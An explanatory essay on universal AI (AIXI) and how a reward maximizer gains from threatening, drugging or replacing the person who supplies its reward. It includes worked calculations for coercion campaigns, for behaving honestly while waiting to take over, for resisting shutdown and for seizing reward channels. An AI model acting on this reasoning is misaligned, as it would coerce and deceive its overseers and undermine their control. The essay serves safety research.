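# Reward supplied by a human to a universal agent, and the agent's incentive to manipulate that person

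## AIXI and the person who supplies its reward

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns from what happens, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still calls it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior.

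Reward in this theory is a number that reaches the agent from outside. In Hutter's early writing, the sender is often a human who watches the agent and rewards it for good work. This person, the reward-giver, is also part of the world on which the agent acts. She can fall for a lie or give in to a threat, and a reward she gives out of fear adds as much to the agent's total as the same reward given out of satisfaction. AIXI is convenient for studying this problem because its definition leaves so little open that its behavior is, in principle, a matter of calculation.

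### The loop between agent and environment

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) divides time into numbered steps. In each step, the agent outputs an action, and the environment then returns a percept consisting of an observation, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and both the agent and the environment may respond to the whole of it.

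Hutter models the agent and its environment as two computers connected by a pair of tapes, one for each direction. Each computer also has a private working tape that the other cannot read. The environment is everything outside the agent's own computation, including the person who supplies the reward. Her thoughts are on the environment's private tape, so the agent receives the reward as a number but cannot read the thoughts behind it.

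Apart from the reward, the agent and its environment are nearly symmetrical, and either machine could be taken for the agent. Hutter includes the reward because, he writes, humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

### What AIXI computes

Write $a_t$ for the action in step $t$, $e_t = o_t r_t$ for the percept with its observation and reward, and $h_t = a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t$ for the history. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the value of a policy in an environment $\nu$ as

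$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{h_t}\gamma_t\,r_t\,\nu^{\pi}(h_t).$$

Here $\nu^{\pi}(h_t)$ is the probability of history $h_t$ when policy $\pi$ interacts with environment $\nu$, $r_t$ is the reward in the last percept of that history, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount factor that sets the weight of the reward at step $t$. The expression is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. AIXI deals with this by averaging over all the computable ones:

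$$\xi^{\pi}(h_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu^{\pi}(h_t).$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the class of computable environments, $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, and $\xi$ is the resulting mixture. In Hutter's original version, an environment is a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses start with much more weight than complex ones. AIXI is the policy with the highest value $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis and favors simpler ones, as AIXI does, is called a universal agent.

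Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also gives the rule in a form that shows the planning step by step. With discount factors added, and with $m$ as the last step of the agent's life, AIXI's action in step $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[\gamma_t r_t+\dots+\gamma_m r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, when run on the universal computer $U$ with the agent's actions as input, reproduce every percept so far and then produce one particular possible future. The square bracket totals the discounted reward in that future. Each $\sum$ to the left of the bracket averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. The agent needs no separate learning mechanism, because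 a program that gets a percept wrong is permanently excluded from the last sum.

The definition leaves several choices open, including the universal computer $U$, on which the model depends only slightly, according to Hutter. The only choice he considers significantly arbitrary is how far ahead the agent looks, which can be set through the discount factors. An agent with a known, finite lifetime needs no discounting. Otherwise the sum of rewards may grow without limit, so later rewards must be discounted to keep it finite. People commonly use $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ below 1, which suits an agent that survives each step with probability $\gamma$ but builds in an arbitrary planning range of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Hutter also considers discounting by a power of the step number, so that the planning range grows with the agent's age, and remarks that people of age $k$ seldom plan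 for more than about the next $k$ years. He prefers $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $t$. This gives the agent a planning range that eventually outgrows any computable function. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that the trade-off between near and distant rewards in an open-ended task has no unique best solution. The choice still matters a good deal to the person supplying the reward, because a short-sighted agent gains little from spending months winning her trust, while a very far-sighted one may find the effort worthwhile.

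AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it. Hutter's restricted version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of length $l$ and running time $t$, but still takes time of order $t\cdot 2^{l}$ per step. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI itself as limit-computable, meaning that a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action. A comment under the LessWrong post *new intro textbook on aixi* corrects this, explaining that exact AIXI is harder to compute than that, partly because of ties between actions, though a machine can compute a good approximation in the limit.

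Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of its environment, because all of its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. This limitation does not protect the person who supplies its reward if human behavior is computable, because some program in AIXI's mixture then describes her, including how she reacts to pressure.

### A person at the keyboard

Suppose that in each of two steps a person gives the agent a page to translate, the agent either translates it or returns it blank, and the person then presses 1 or 0, which becomes the reward. Only two programs are left in the mixture (in reality there would be infinitely many). In program A, the person presses 1 for a translation and 0 for a blank page. In program B, she does the reverse. B is one bit longer, so A has twice its weight (2/3 against 1/3). The first reward counts in full and the second counts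 half.

The way to solve this is to work backwards from the last step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* does in its general recursion: the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the value of the best continuation. Say the agent translates the first page. With probability 2/3 the person presses 1, which eliminates B. The agent translates again and gets another 1, for a total of 1 + ½. With probability 1/3 she presses 0, which eliminates A, and the agent returns the second page blank for a total of ½. The expected total is

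$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{7}{6}.$$

The same steps give 5/6 for starting with a blank page. So the agent translates, and after one keypress it can identify what this person rewards.

That is what the reward-giver hoped for, but AIXI's calculation contains no term for the quality of the translation or for her wishes. She appears in it only as the part of each program that determines the next reward.

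### What the arrangement promises and what it assumes

On his page for the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter writes that AI systems should have the goal of being useful to humans, and that this is difficult because neither the utility function nor the environment is known in advance. Having a person supply the reward gets around both problems. She only has to recognize a good translation, not define one. For chess, it is enough to send +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. Hutter expects AIXI to learn even from rather crude teachers, as long as the reward tends to favor the right behavior.

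Experiments give some support to the idea that one reward-driven agent can learn many things. MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable approximation of AIXI, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The reward in these experiments came from the games, so there was no person supplying it whom the agent could manipulate.

AIXI cannot do well at every task, as a counterexample from Hutter shows. In each of two environments, the first action decides everything. In one, action 1 leads to full reward forever and action 0 to none, while in the other the reverse is true. No agent can do well in both, because it has to choose before it has learned anything. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

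That guarantee is about reward. It extends to translations only if doing the task is and remains the best way to get reward. In the example of the two pages, the agent could have a third option, printing a message that threatens the reward-giver's family. If both programs predict that she will then press 1 in this step and the next, the threat is worth 1 + ½ = 3/2. This is more than 7/6, so the formula selects the threat.

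If the agent had been certain of program A, translating would also have been worth 3/2, the same as the threat. Translating is worth less here because the agent is unsure what will please her, and it would be worth less still if the pages were too hard to translate reliably, but neither problem affects the threat. She can restore the premise by pressing 0 after every threat, if she can hold out and the agent's hypotheses predict that she will. The definition of AIXI doesn't guarantee the premise, which depends on the person and on what the agent can do to her.

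### A reward that arrives and a utility function that the agent applies

The agent in the example is a reward maximizer, meaning it chooses actions to maximize the expected sum of its future rewards. Decision theory more commonly starts from a utility function, which assigns a value to a whole history or a state of the world whether or not anybody sends a reward. The terms can be confusing because Hutter's 2003 article also calls the total of future rewards "utility".

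Maximizing reward and maximizing a utility function are mathematically similar. If the sum $\sum_t\gamma_t r_t$ is replaced by another function $u$ of the history, the agent maximizes the expected value of $u$ instead. Wyeth and Hutter generalize AIXI in this way, with the ordinary reward sum as a special case. They also quote the reward hypothesis of the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, which says that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a *received* signal. Proofs supporting the hypothesis typically assume that the present state contains everything relevant about the past, which need not be true of AIXI's environments.

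AIXI maximizes the reward it receives, and this makes a large practical difference. If the translating agent instead had a utility function that counted correct translations in its history, a threat would earn it nothing, because it wouldn't get any pages translated. The keypress would be at most evidence about whether a translation was right. The agent would do its own scoring, so it would have no one to pressure for reward. But somebody would have to write a program that recognizes a correct translation, which is the work the reward was supposed to save. The agent would also still be scoring what reaches its senses, so forged observations could fool it, or it could be tempted to forge them.

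### Hutter's warning

Hutter saw early on that the person who supplies the reward could be in danger. A short passage on pages 238–239 of *Universal Artificial Intelligence* discusses this danger in nearly the same words as the 2003 article. The example is a robot in the real world whose owner can reward it for doing its job. A broken robot receives less reward, and one with a flat battery is dead and receives none from then on, so maximizing reward also gives the robot a reason to look after its hardware. Maintenance becomes an instrumental goal, pursued only because it helps with the final objective.

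Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent may raise its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human "teachers". He calls this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not a defect particular to AIXI, because he argues that any intelligence superior to ours can manipulate us.

He adds that where there are no humans to manipulate, for example where the reward serves the agent's survival, AIXI may hack directly into its reward feedback. This second danger worries him less because such hacking is unlikely to help the agent survive in the long term. AIXI will therefore probably resist it, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of their long-term effects.

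The drug comparison is weaker than it first appears. Death cuts off later rewards, so a reward maximizer has reason not to seize the reward channel and then let its battery run down. But it could seize the channel and keep charging the battery, and setting its reward to the maximum need not damage a robot the way heroin damages a body. The argument also does not cover manipulating the teachers, which poses no obvious risk to the agent's survival unless a teacher notices and can switch it off. Hutter gives no reason to expect the agent to refrain from such manipulation.

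In 2012 Hutter returned to the subject with a thought experiment in which AIXI controls Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO and is rewarded partly for the state of its battery and body and partly by teachers. He asked whether the robot would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and answered "likely no", again because death would make the long-term reward small. But this time he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which examines an AIXI-like agent that can alter its own inputs. He also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward, without adding "likely no". He thought that many of the answers would depend on the robot's upbringing, and that some of the questions needed rigorous study before anyone risked the experiment.

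In his 2005 book, Hutter attributed the danger to teachers to superior intelligence as such. His more recent view, set out with Wyeth, is more pessimistic and attributes the danger to AIXI's objective. They say that maximizing expected returns would arguably lead AIXI to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose to administer. They give this as a reason to look for agents with other goals.

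## Why a reward maximizer gains from pressure on the reward-giver

In the example of the two pages, the threat beat honest translation because both programs predicted that the reward-giver would give in. Everitt and Hutter (2018) study the arrangement without that assumption in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. In their model, a person holds a remote control with a thumbs-up button that sends a reward of 1 and a thumbs-down button that sends 0. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of the rewards it receives, and they look for every point at which an action could affect that sum. They superseded the report in 2019 with a further study of tampering, but this simple model is enough to derive the incentive.

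### Where an action can reach the reward

The intended route from an action to a reward has four links:

$$a_t\;\to\;s_t\;\to\;o^H_t\;\to\;H_t\;\to\;r_t.$$

The action $a_t$ changes the state of the world $s_t$, and the person observes part of that state, $o^H_t$. $H_t$ stands for the person and how she reacts to what she observes, and her reaction determines the reward $r_t$. The agent observes only the reward and has to infer $s_t$, $o^H_t$ and $H_t$.

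The designer wants the agent to raise the reward by improving the state of the world. But the reward-giver's eyes, brain and remote control are part of that world, and the agent can act on any of them directly. A robot with its reward button on its head could change the signal by banging its head against a wall. An agent could change what the reward-giver observes by hacking her news feed and adding stories about how great it has made the world. Or it could invent a drug that makes people happy and ready to approve of anything, and give her unlimited access to it. Everitt and Hutter made up these cases, but they also cite a real one, in which an agent whose task was to grasp an object instead placed its hand where a non-expert would think it was holding the object.

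In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes an agent that first earns reward by helping a person, then operates on her brain so that the reward comes whether it helps or not. In 2001, Hibbard himself had proposed that AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that this happiness should reinforce its behavior. He later pointed out that such an agent may also alter people so that they express more happiness.

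Having a person send the reward prevents some kinds of tampering. If a program computed the reward from the agent's own camera, the agent could gain by blinding the camera or pointing it at something pleasant. A human reward-giver judges by what she sees herself, so these tricks achieve nothing. There is also no written reward function that could contain a mistake. Everitt and Hutter consider these the hardest problems to avoid with a programmed reward function, yet they conclude that human reward "offers more problems than solutions", because similar problems arise with the person.

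Everitt and Hutter point out that far from everyone agrees that a person with a flattering news feed and an endless supply of a happy drug has little to complain about. They refer to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience she likes, though none of it is really happening. Even someone who thinks such a person is well off could not defend threats on the same grounds, because threats work by making her unhappy.

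### The robot and the vinyl records

In one scenario, a household robot's owner rewards it by remote control. The remote works only with her fingerprint, and the rewards travel over a secure, encrypted channel. The robot takes her vinyl records hostage, so it doesn't need to defeat any of this security. It warns her that she will lose a record if she gives it less than the maximum reward, if anyone approaches it, or if its charging outlet loses power.

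The security measures protect only the step from the person to the reward. A fingerprint establishes who pressed the button, but not why. The robot does not tamper with this step or any other. It puts the records in danger, the owner sees the danger correctly, and because she loves her records, she sends an authentic reward signal. The threat thus produces reward through the same process that the designer meant for good housework. Everitt and Hutter accordingly describe the problem as a mismatch between what the owner wants and what she rewards, because a person under coercion gives high reward in situations she dislikes.

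Coercion is harder to prevent than a forged signal. Better encryption would stop a robot from forging button presses, but to stop it from taking hostages, the designer would have to keep it away from everything its owner cares about or find an owner who doesn't give in.

### Theorem 21

Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1. If a history has a reward of 1 at every step, then

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k r_k=\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k,$$

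and no other history can have a higher total, because no reward exceeds 1. This one line is the whole proof of Everitt and Hutter's Theorem 21, which states that any history with maximal reward throughout is optimal for a reward maximizer, whatever tampering produced it. The theorem covers tampering with the signal, with the person and with her observations, as well as changes to the agent's own policy, in any combination.

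It also holds whether or not the reward-giver starts out by punishing tampering. If she kept answering every trick with a 0, the history would not have maximal reward throughout. But the agent may be able to change her resolve, and after enough of the drug she may no longer enforce her rule. Everitt and Hutter discuss a parallel theorem for programmed reward functions and comment that punishing tampering seems ineffective against an agent with a high ability to tamper, because such an agent can replace the function that punishes it.

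The theorem establishes only that a reward maximizer's objective contains nothing that counts against tampering as such. The theorem gives the agent no reason to prefer tampering, because an agent that translates every page perfectly and gets a 1 each time also reaches the maximum. Nor does it show that the agent can reach the maximum by tampering, or that an attempt would be worth the risk. A robot that tries to take a hostage and fails may be shut down for good. Whether the agent tampers depends on its chances of success, how long success takes and how much reward it would get otherwise.

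### When a campaign pays better than work

Suppose that honest work earns an average of 0.6 per step. Alternatively, the agent can stop working and spend five steps on a campaign to control the reward-giver, with no reward in the meantime. With probability $p$ the campaign succeeds and the agent gets 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise she takes away its reward for good. With discount factor $\gamma$, and with the first reward counting in full, the two plans are worth

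$$V_{\text{work}}=\frac{0.6}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{campaign}}=\frac{p\,\gamma^5}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent therefore prefers the campaign when

$$p>\frac{0.6}{\gamma^5}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ it needs a success probability above 0.63, and at $\gamma=0.95$ above 0.78. At $\gamma=0.9$ the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the agent keeps working even if the campaign is certain to succeed. Replacing 0.6 with other levels of honest pay gives the following thresholds:

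| Discount factor | Approximate planning range | Honest pay 0.3 | Honest pay 0.6 | Honest pay 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.39 | 0.78 | never |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.51 | never | never |

Patience matters here only because the campaign takes time. If a threat worked at once, the factor $\gamma^5$ would disappear, and the agent would make the threat at any discount factor as long as $p$ was above 0.6. Short horizons, which some researchers propose as a remedy, are therefore a better defense against slow manipulation than against quick intimidation. If the agent's discounting makes its planning range grow with age, five steps without reward matter less and less as it gets older, and the threshold for $p$ falls toward 0.6.

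The reward for honest work matters just as much. A difficult task or a strict reward-giver lowers that reward and makes the pressure campaign more attractive, even if the agent is doing the best honest work it can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that tampering could bring maximal reward at every time step, including those when the agent finds no way to satisfy a human request. In this example, the reward-giver could remove the incentive to apply pressure by giving a reward of 1 at every step regardless of the work, but then the agent would have no reason to translate anything.

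The example is harsh about failure, since an agent that fails never earns anything again. Suppose instead that the reward-giver forgives it and lets it go back to work at 0.6. The condition becomes

$$\gamma^5\,[\,p+0.6\,(1-p)\,]>0.6.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the success probability the agent needs falls from 0.63 to about 0.08. At $\gamma=0.95$, the threshold is 0.44. A far-sighted agent would therefore try a campaign that fails nine times out of ten, if it can resume work afterwards as though nothing had happened.

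### Ability, and reasons to wait

An agent becomes more likely to succeed at controlling its reward-giver as it learns more about people and gains more ways to act on them. In the original example, an agent with a 0.3 chance of success works honestly at all three discount factors. If the chance rises to 0.7, the same agent with the same objective starts the campaign at $\gamma=0.99$, so its earlier honesty is no evidence of good will, although the reward-giver may take it that way.

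The agent may also gain more by waiting. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the campaign's chance of success is 0.7 now but will be 0.8 in fifty steps. Honest work forever is worth 60, an immediate campaign is worth about 67, and fifty steps of honest work followed by the campaign are worth about 70. The agent chooses the last plan, and for those fifty steps its conduct is indistinguishable from an honest worker's.

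*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a version of this argument without the numbers. A simple agent may merely associate high reward with satisfying people, but one that understands the world better may see that it could control the reward directly. If humans would shut it down on discovering the tampering, it has to wait until it has a workable plan for taking over. The reward available after the takeover could be so much greater that the agent pursues reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion. This last conclusion requires a very far-sighted agent. In the example above, the fifty honest steps still contribute about a third of the total reward, so the agent has a good reason to do them properly.

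Everitt and Hutter also have a result that connects ability with usefulness. They define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility function and the designer's, after putting the two on a common scale, and prove that

$$\text{value to the designer}\;\ge\;\text{value by the agent's own standard}-\text{misalignment}.$$

This is only a lower bound, and a badly misaligned agent may be much more useful than the bound requires. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter thought this was true of most AI systems of the time, which did useful work because limited intelligence and physical restrictions kept them from optimizing their flawed objectives to the extreme. They expected these limits to stop working for highly intelligent agents. The inequality doesn't prove this, because a lower bound on usefulness can't show that usefulness will fall. The campaign example is a better reason to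 expect it, because honest work is no longer the agent's best plan once the chance of success passes the threshold.

### Replacing the reward-giver

A person under threat is not a very dependable source of reward, because she may escape, fall ill or decide to accept losing her records. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, summarize Dewey's argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that AIXI-like agents will in general locate and modify the parts of their environment that generate their rewards. An agent that depends on human users for reward will try to replace them with a mechanism that delivers reward more reliably. Muehlhauser and Hibbard add that such results don't depend on infinite computation, so the argument also applies to computable relatives of AIXI. As an alternative, Dewey proposed agents that learn what people value.

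The difference that reliability makes is easy to calculate. Suppose that the agent has already forced the reward-giver to pay 1 at every step, but that after each step there is a 1% chance that the arrangement collapses and the reward stops for good. At $\gamma=0.99$, her future payments are worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\cdot 0.99}\approx 50.$$

Coercion this fragile is not worth starting, even if it is sure to work at first. A mechanism that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100, while undisturbed honest work at 0.6 per step is worth 60. Installing the mechanism is therefore worthwhile if the five-step campaign has more than a 63% chance of succeeding.

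Honest arrangements also end, because reward-givers retire and die. If the same 1% risk applies to a reward-giver who gives the full reward of 1 for honest work, her rewards are also worth about 50. A five-step campaign to install a permanent mechanism is worth about $95p$, so the agent prefers it when $p$ is above 0.53. Giving the full reward removed the incentive in the earlier example, where she would continue forever. Here the agent can still gain by replacing her, because she will eventually retire or die.

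No real mechanism lasts forever either, but it only has to outlast the reward-giver by enough to make up for the reward lost while installing it. The agent must also give enough weight to later reward. At $\gamma=0.9$, a mortal reward-giver who always gives full reward is worth about 9.2, while a permanent mechanism that is certain to start giving reward after five steps is worth only 5.9, so the agent leaves her in place.

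### Whether concern for survival protects her

Hutter replied that concern for long-term survival would probably keep AIXI from hacking its reward. This amounts to saying that the campaign has a low $p$. If tampering usually ends with the agent's destruction, a reward maximizer has good reason to abstain. But that reason holds only while $p$ is low, and the agent can try to raise $p$.

The same concern for survival also gives the agent an interest in whoever can switch it off. The threat made by the robot with the vinyl records covers its charging outlet as well as its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI that wanted its tampering to continue would want to keep humans from turning it off, which may give it an incentive to disempower or eliminate them. An agent that worries about its long-term survival may therefore have reason to secure both its source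 of reward and its power supply, because leaving the reward-giver in charge of them is a risk to it.

AIXI values survival only as a means to reward, so the importance of survival depends on how much reward it expects if it lives compared with if it dies. In his 2012 list of questions about an AIXI robot, Hutter considered suicide likely if the robot's upbringing had led it to believe in a heaven of eternal maximal reward, and unlikely if it expected a hell.

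The probabilities that AIXI's mixture assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. They prove that rescaling the rewards by a positive linear transformation can turn a suicidal agent into one that preserves itself dogmatically. Such a rescaling wouldn't change the behavior of an agent that can't die.

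A dead agent gets no reward, which amounts to a 0 at every later step. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no life is worse than death, so the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. If we subtract 1 from every reward, honest work earns −0.4 per step instead of 0.6, for a total of −40 at $\gamma=0.99$, while being switched off still earns 0. The agent would then rather be switched off than work, and threatening to destroy it for tampering would not deter it. Hutter's reply therefore needs a reward scale on which death is bad, but that scale also gives the agent a reason to resist the people who could switch it off. Martin and colleagues also found that the agent's belief in its own survival grows over time, so the threat of death presumably restrains it less as it ages.

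Hutter later helped make the case against relying on this restraint. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review the arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over us, to intervene in how its reward is provided. They treat this as a dangerous incentive of reinforcement learning in general, and design a variant of AIXI meant to lack it.

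### With the button in hand

People also disagree about what the agent would do after seizing the source of its reward. A forum comment, *Did you check the claim that we have something dangerously unfriendly?*, describes two possibilities. The agent might do nothing but press its reward button, since every plan that includes pressing it leads to the same maximal reward. Or it might keep acting in the world, for instance by building itself a spaceship.

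The plans tie exactly only if the agent is certain to keep the button. AIXI is never certain of this, because its mixture always includes programs that fit the whole history so far but in which somebody later takes the button away. Suppose it puts the risk of losing the button at one in a thousand per step. At $\gamma=0.99$, pressing the button is worth about 91 with this risk and 100 without it, so the agent would go without reward for up to nine steps to eliminate the risk. At $\gamma=0.9$ the two values are 9.91 and 10, and the agent would not give up even one step of reward. It would build defenses only if it could keep pressing the button while doing so.

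## Why more reward data does not settle what the reward means

The agent discussed so far has believed from the start that controlling the reward-giver or her button would bring it more reward. An agent that has only ever translated pages for a fair-minded person has no direct evidence of this. Even so, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that more well-judged rewards won't teach it that reward stands for good work. They find that an agent that learns about its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is whatever the sender wanted it to indicate.

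### A number on a box

The argument starts from a case that favors the designer, in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, because nobody could write one, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

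Under the distal hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box and therefore tracks the state of the world. Under the proximal hypothesis, reward equals the number that the camera sees, which is closer to the agent's own computation. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly, and Bayes's rule leaves their relative weight where it was:

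$$\frac{w(\text{proximal}\mid h_t)}{w(\text{distal}\mid h_t)}=\frac{w(\text{proximal})}{w(\text{distal})}.$$

If a person has always pressed 1 to reward the agent when a page satisfied her, and never otherwise, then "the page satisfied her" and "she pressed 1" explain the record equally well. After a million such rewards, the agent is exactly as undecided between the two explanations as it was before the first.

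The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The number on the paper then arrives as reward, which refutes the distal hypothesis. Anyone who knows how the agent works could have predicted this, because its program treats any signal that arrives through the wire as reward. The agent has learned something true about its reward, but the designer would prefer that it not act on it.

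### What one test is worth

Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps to live and honest work pays 0.6 per step under either hypothesis. It can spend one step on the test, holding up a paper with a 1 on it. If the proximal hypothesis is right, it receives 1 in that step and in every later step. If the distal hypothesis is right, it receives 0 for the wasted step and goes back to work. With $p$ as its degree of belief in the proximal hypothesis, the test is worthwhile when

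$$1000\,p+599.4\,(1-p)>600,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{0.6}{400.6}\approx 0.0015.$$

An agent that is 99.8% sure that reward comes from good work will therefore still run the test. If the agent lives for $T$ steps, the threshold is $0.6/(0.4\,T+0.6)$, which is 13% for ten steps and about 0.00015% for a million.

If AIXI considers only these two hypotheses and the proximal one is nine bits longer, the proximal one gets about 0.19% of the belief, because each extra bit halves its weight, and the agent tests it. At ten bits it gets 0.10%, and the agent doesn't test it. Doubling the agent's lifetime adds only about one bit to this limit, so a life of a million steps raises it from nine bits to nineteen. If the designer knew how to create a bias of a hundred bits against the proximal hypothesis, it would prevent the test over any lifetime she could care about.

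The example also assumes that nobody takes the paper away. If somebody removes it after ten steps and the agent returns to honest work, the threshold goes back up to 13%, because most of the test's value comes from the control that follows it.

### From the piece of paper to a fortress

Cohen and colleagues generalize the argument with six numbered assumptions, which Cohen goes through in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

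1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does. It therefore thinks of the proximal hypothesis.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and weighs the costs and benefits of learning, so it compares testing with carrying on.
3. It has no large built-in bias toward the distal hypothesis, so the proximal one gets enough weight to be worth testing.
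4. The test costs little under either hypothesis.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. Taking lasting control of the reward is such an achievement.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. Human resistance therefore fails.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and then tries to keep a 1 in the camera's view for as long as possible. A piece of paper with a 1 on it would work poorly, because people would take it down and switch off the agent. The agent needs a plan that people cannot stop, and under the last two assumptions it has one.

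*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the argument in The Conversation, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the things that could still damage the camera. The agent could always use more energy to reduce these risks a little further. Its objective does not penalize energy use, so it would use any amount to cut the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million. People need some of that energy to grow food, and the article concludes that none would be left for them to live on.

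One of the podcast's hosts objected that the agent could more easily hack its own computer and set its reward to the maximum. Cohen replied that this would work under some hypotheses, but only if the agent also secured the computer, because otherwise people would shut it down the next day. He added that an agent almost certain of maximal reward would avoid unprecedented steps, such as taking its own computer apart, in case something went wrong. The same caution ought to apply to huge construction projects, since an agent whose risk of failure is already one in ten billion has no reason to start a project riskier than that. The claim that the agent would use every last joule of energy is therefore less secure than the claim that it would take control in the first place.

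### Where the assumptions are weakest

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner disputes the argument's starting point, saying that training by reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. On Hear This Idea, Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games fifty times. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. Cohen's reply holds for agents that have to learn new goals as they go, but it doesn't establish whether trained systems form such hypotheses about their goals.

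The third assumption fails in at least one case, as Cohen points out. For a chess program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one involving planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and the moment when this computer records a win. A rational agent would not sacrifice a pawn to test the second hypothesis. But Cohen thinks an agent doing economically useful work has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

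This is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference, and the result in the example depends on only about ten bits, roughly enough to pick one item out of a thousand. A different choice of universal computer for AIXI could easily change the relative length of two programs by that much, though Hutter regards the choice as a minor matter.

The other host suggested that the designer could create the bias by covering the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that if a person marks them by pressing a button, the agent can switch to an amended proximal hypothesis, in which reward is the number the camera sees *while nobody presses the button*. The amended hypothesis is longer than the old one, while the distal hypothesis hasn't changed, so he thought that enough such moves might help and wanted to see people investigate them. Repetition alone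 would not be enough, because one amendment covers any number of presses, so the designer would need many exceptions with no simple rule in common.

The fourth assumption is more demanding than it looks, because a test can alarm people as well as lose the agent a little reward. If there is a 1% chance that somebody notices the paper and shuts the agent down for good, the agent must give the proximal hypothesis a probability of at least 1.7%, instead of 0.15%, for the test to be worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, the threshold rises to 17%. Close supervision therefore discourages the test even when it is far from reliable. Cohen expects a very intelligent agent to find a test that risks little in most settings, although he accepts that even one lost step matters a lot to an agent with a very short horizon. The agent may also learn the result without running a test, if glare on the lens ever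 turns a 0.3 into a 0.8 and the agent can work out what happened.

The sixth assumption concerns human resistance. Cohen doubts that having other advanced AIs stand guard would strengthen that resistance if the guards are also reward maximizers. The agent could offer to secure maximal reward for them too, and they would have no reason to refuse. When a host proposed giving one AI the goal of thwarting the other, Cohen compared this to having two people shoot at the same basket from opposite sides and hoping that their balls collide every time.

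The assumption also treats the contest as one that only one side can win, although people and the agent could both gain from a deal in which people supply electricity and repairs and the agent leaves them alone. People would have something to offer only while the agent needed them. Cohen expects two equally advanced AIs to make a similar deal with each other that excludes people, since a defense against comets protects both AIs' rewards.

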